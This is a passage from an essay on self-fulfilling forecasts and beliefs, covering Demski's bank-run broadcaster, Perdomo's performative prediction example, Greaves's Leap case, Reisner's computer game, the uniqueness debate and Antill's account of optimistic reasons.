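Demski describes a fictional broadcaster, Popular News Network, that forecasts the number of bank runs each week. The network reports as accurately as it can, and if several reports would be accurate, it chooses the one that leads to the fewest runs. Runs still keep increasing, because about 5% more happen than the network forecasts.

Suppose the forecast is 10 runs one week and each new forecast is the previous week's total. The forecasts then rise to 10.5, 11.0 and 11.6, doubling in about 14 weeks. Zero runs is a fixed point, since a forecast of zero produces none, but it is unstable because the reporters move away from it by honestly correcting their errors.

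The network's executives then ask the reporters to publish numbers 10% below their honest forecasts. If viewers believe the published numbers, the number of runs is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 each week and halves in about 12 weeks. Demski objects that the published numbers are no longer probabilities or forecasts in any useful sense, and that viewers who notice the policy can correct for the 10% cut. If they all do, runs grow by 5% a week again, and the network has also lost its reputation for accuracy.

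The idea of shading beliefs towards success comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts by predicting that it will do what it wants. Demski also considers putting the bias in the robot's motor instead of its beliefs. The motor would read the robot's probabilities, tilt them towards the better outcome, and act on the result, so that only good actions would be fixed points. He finds this unsatisfying because the motor would need a way to determine which outcome is better, and if it had one, the robot might as well choose its actions in the usual way.

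This problem doesn't arise in the bank-run case, because correcting forecasts by past errors moves them toward the low forecast. The network's case is harder because the same correction leads away from the outcome that the other rule would choose. A forecaster who understood the response map could correctly announce zero runs immediately. One who had only the record of past forecasts and outcomes would have to infer this from how the excess shrinks in proportion to the forecast.

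### Accurate forecasts that tell nobody anything

Perdomo reached a similar conclusion in machine learning. A forecaster can find his randomised predictors efficiently by running an online algorithm such as defensive forecasting, storing the rule it uses in each round, and then picking one of the stored rules at random for each new person. With ten continuous tests and a million outcomes, this guarantees with 99% probability that no test will detect an average error above about 1.4 percentage points.

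Such predictions can still have the largest error of any. In Perdomo's construction, the probability of the event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise, so any single forecast is wrong by one percentage point.

Suppose the forecaster announces 0.5 half the time and a number very slightly above 0.5 the rest of the time. The event happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and just over 49% of the time after the higher one, so the average forecast matches the average outcome. A test whose result changes continuously with the forecast gives nearly the same result for both forecasts, so the errors of +0.01 and −0.01 nearly cancel. The forecaster can come as close as desired to passing any such test by making the gap between the two forecasts small enough.

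| Forecast | Probability of the event | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.166 |
| Mixture around 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The mixture has the largest error of any forecast. Retraining would also lead to it. A forecaster who started at 0.2 and replaced each forecast with the resulting frequency would move up by one percentage point a round and reach 0.5 after 30 rounds.

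Suppose the event is that a student graduates, and that students respond to their forecasts in this way. If the school told every student that they were certain to graduate, 99% would. If it used the mixture instead, its forecasts would pass every continuous test of accuracy, but half of the students would drop out. Real students don't respond so strongly, but the example shows that the tests would not alert the school to the problem.

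Perdomo suggests that the goals of prediction may need rethinking. He doesn't conclude that forecasters should simply minimise their squared error. In his construction, that would make forecasts of 0 and 1 equally good, although a school has good reason to prefer 1. He notes that a loss function can reward the outcome itself, for example by subtracting a point for every student who graduates. Unlike FixDT, such a loss would not require the forecast to be accurate.

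### Whether the evidence allows more than one belief

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for individual beliefs. Greaves, who also devised the case that inspired Alice's promotion, gives an example called Leap. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his degree of belief that he will succeed. The response map is f(p) = p, so every credence is a fixed point. Three plausible rules for choosing among them give three different answers.

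- Bob could choose the credence with the best expected accuracy, counting its effect on the jump. The average quadratic score is highest at both 0 and 1, so accuracy tells him to be certain, but leaves open whether he should be certain of success or of failure.
- He could judge possible credences by his present one. If he now believes 0.7, the chance is 0.7, and the most accurate credence for an event with that chance is 0.7. So he should keep whatever credence he has, and any credence is permissible.
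- He could follow FixDT, which permits any credence and tells him to choose the one he would like best. He should be certain that he will make it.

Such cases challenge accuracy-first epistemology, which Konek and Levinstein describe in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. On this view, accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs, and rules such as obeying the laws of probability are binding because they help people to be accurate.

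One of Greaves's harder cases shows how aiming only at accuracy can favor a belief that contradicts conclusive evidence. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague is an excellent judge of what Charlie thinks, and the more strongly he expects her to believe in his guilt, the more likely he is to have scrambled some files containing, say, ten statements. He scrambles them by tossing a coin for each statement to decide whether to replace it with its opposite. If Charlie believes the evidence, the colleague will have scrambled the files, and she can do no better than a credence of 0.5 in each statement, for a total squared error of 2.5. If she manages to be certain that he is innocent, the files are reliable, and her total squared error is 1, all from being wrong about him.

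Ignoring conclusive evidence to be right about other things doesn't seem rational. Requiring a fixed point gives a more sensible result here. The colleague is guilty whatever Charlie believes, so the only fixed point is certainty that the colleague is guilty and a credence of 0.5 in each statement.

#### The case against uniqueness

Leap also bears on the dispute over the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a given body of evidence makes only one attitude to any proposition rational. Permissivists deny this. Bob has all the relevant evidence about his chances, and it seems to allow every credence from 0 to 1.

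*Another argument against uniqueness* builds its counterexamples from "Safespot" propositions, which are guaranteed to be true if the person adopts a certain attitude to them. It relies on the principle that it is rational for people to believe something if they know their belief would be true, and it extends this principle to degrees of belief. Kopec (2015) also argues from a similar case in *A Counterexample to the Uniqueness Thesis*. Defenders of uniqueness often add that people should suspend judgement when they have equal reason to believe something and its opposite, but someone who does so about a self-fulfilling proposition passes up a belief that was certain to be true.

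The philosopher Andrew Reisner uses a similar case against evidentialism, the view that only evidence can give people reasons to believe things. The seminar handout *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017) discusses the case. Alice must predict the number a computer will display, and the computer can read her beliefs. If she believes the number will be n, the computer shows n/2 + 1 if n is 0 or more, and n/2 − 1 if n is negative. If she has no belief of this form, or several, it shows 16.

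Only 2 and −2 come true when Alice believes them. Reisner argues that her evidence doesn't favour either, since she doesn't know in advance what she will believe. Yet she is permitted to believe that the number will be 2 or that it will be −2, but not that it will be any other number. So her reason for believing one of them can't come from evidence.

The handout raises several problems for this argument.

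- Alice has other safe beliefs, such as that some number will appear, or that the number will be 2, −2 or 16. Reisner has to explain why she can't settle for one of those.
- Her reasons change once she has formed a belief. Beforehand, she can say only that a belief in 2 would be true if she had it. Afterwards, she can say that she does believe it and that this makes it true, which is ordinary evidence.
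- It isn't obvious that her belief has to be stable. Perhaps she should suspend judgement, notice that the computer will then show 16, believe that, notice that it will now show 9, and so on through 5.5 and 3.75.
- If the computer always adds 1 to the number she believes, no number is safe, and Reisner's reasoning seems to forbid every attitude she could take. The handout's author is inclined to accept that Alice should then suspend judgement and that no stable belief is available.

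The last two problems correspond to retraining and to the liar sentence. The slope in Reisner's game is 0.5, so if Alice kept correcting her belief for long enough, she would end up at 2, or at −2 if she started with a negative number. Tal and Silva argue that philosophers should treat self-fulfilling and self-defeating beliefs together, since both appear to leave people without sufficient reason for any one belief. They examine both using a version of evidentialism that takes account of what a person knows.

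#### Two ways to keep uniqueness

Anantharaman (2021), in *Permissivism and self‐fulfilling propositions*, replies that self-fulfilling cases aren't counterexamples, because epistemic rationality doesn't govern them. He thinks epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that don't depend on the mind, not just having true beliefs. He supports this by arguing that these cases feel different from the inside, that different norms guide people in them, and that belief relates differently to evidence. Ross (2021), in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, argues that four of five well-known counterexamples fail and that a slight change to Uniqueness can accommodate the fifth.

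Anantharaman's distinction fits Leap well, because only Bob's confidence determines his chances. It is harder to apply when a forecast has only some influence. If forecasting p gives an event the probability 0.64 + 0.2p, 0.8 is the only accurate forecast, and a forecaster would need a good deal of evidence to find it. In the bank-run case, evidence about depositors narrows the accurate forecasts to three. It would be odd to say that epistemic rationality has no authority over a question when evidence can rule out almost every answer. On a more modest version of the view, evidence would determine the set of fixed points, and something else would determine the choice among them.

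#### Letting practical reasons decide

Some philosophers hold that a person may make that choice for practical reasons, since they will be right whatever they decide. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, agrees that people should believe whatever would be best if true, but rejects this explanation. He points out that wanting to have a true belief is different from wanting to know whether a particular thing is true. Someone who knows that any belief about the jump will be correct still has no reason to think the jump will succeed rather than fail.

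Antill distinguishes pragmatic reasons, which show that it would be good to have a belief, from optimistic reasons, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. Suppose a tennis player will win a match if she believes she will win and lose it if she believes she will lose, and someone offers her a prize for believing she will lose. The prize is a pragmatic reason, and the value of winning is an optimistic one. Antill argues that only optimistic reasons can properly support the belief. If the player knows that the result depends on her belief, she can decide the result and so know it, just as people know what they will do this evening because they have decided to do it. The usual objection to wishful thinking, that wishing doesn't affect the facts, doesn't apply here because her belief determines the result.

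FixDT's instrumental rule doesn't make this distinction unless its utility function does. If the newspaper's utility includes advertising revenue, and alarming forecasts attract more readers, it may print 90% under this rule, and the forecast would be accurate. Under Antill's rule it would print 10%, if his account extends from beliefs that guarantee their own truth to forecasts that only change a probability. Even then, people may disagree about which outcome is best. Depositors would choose 10%, but an investor who had bet against the bank's shares would choose 90%. The newspaper's evidence about banks can't settle this disagreement, so it is deciding on behalf of everyone the forecast affects.
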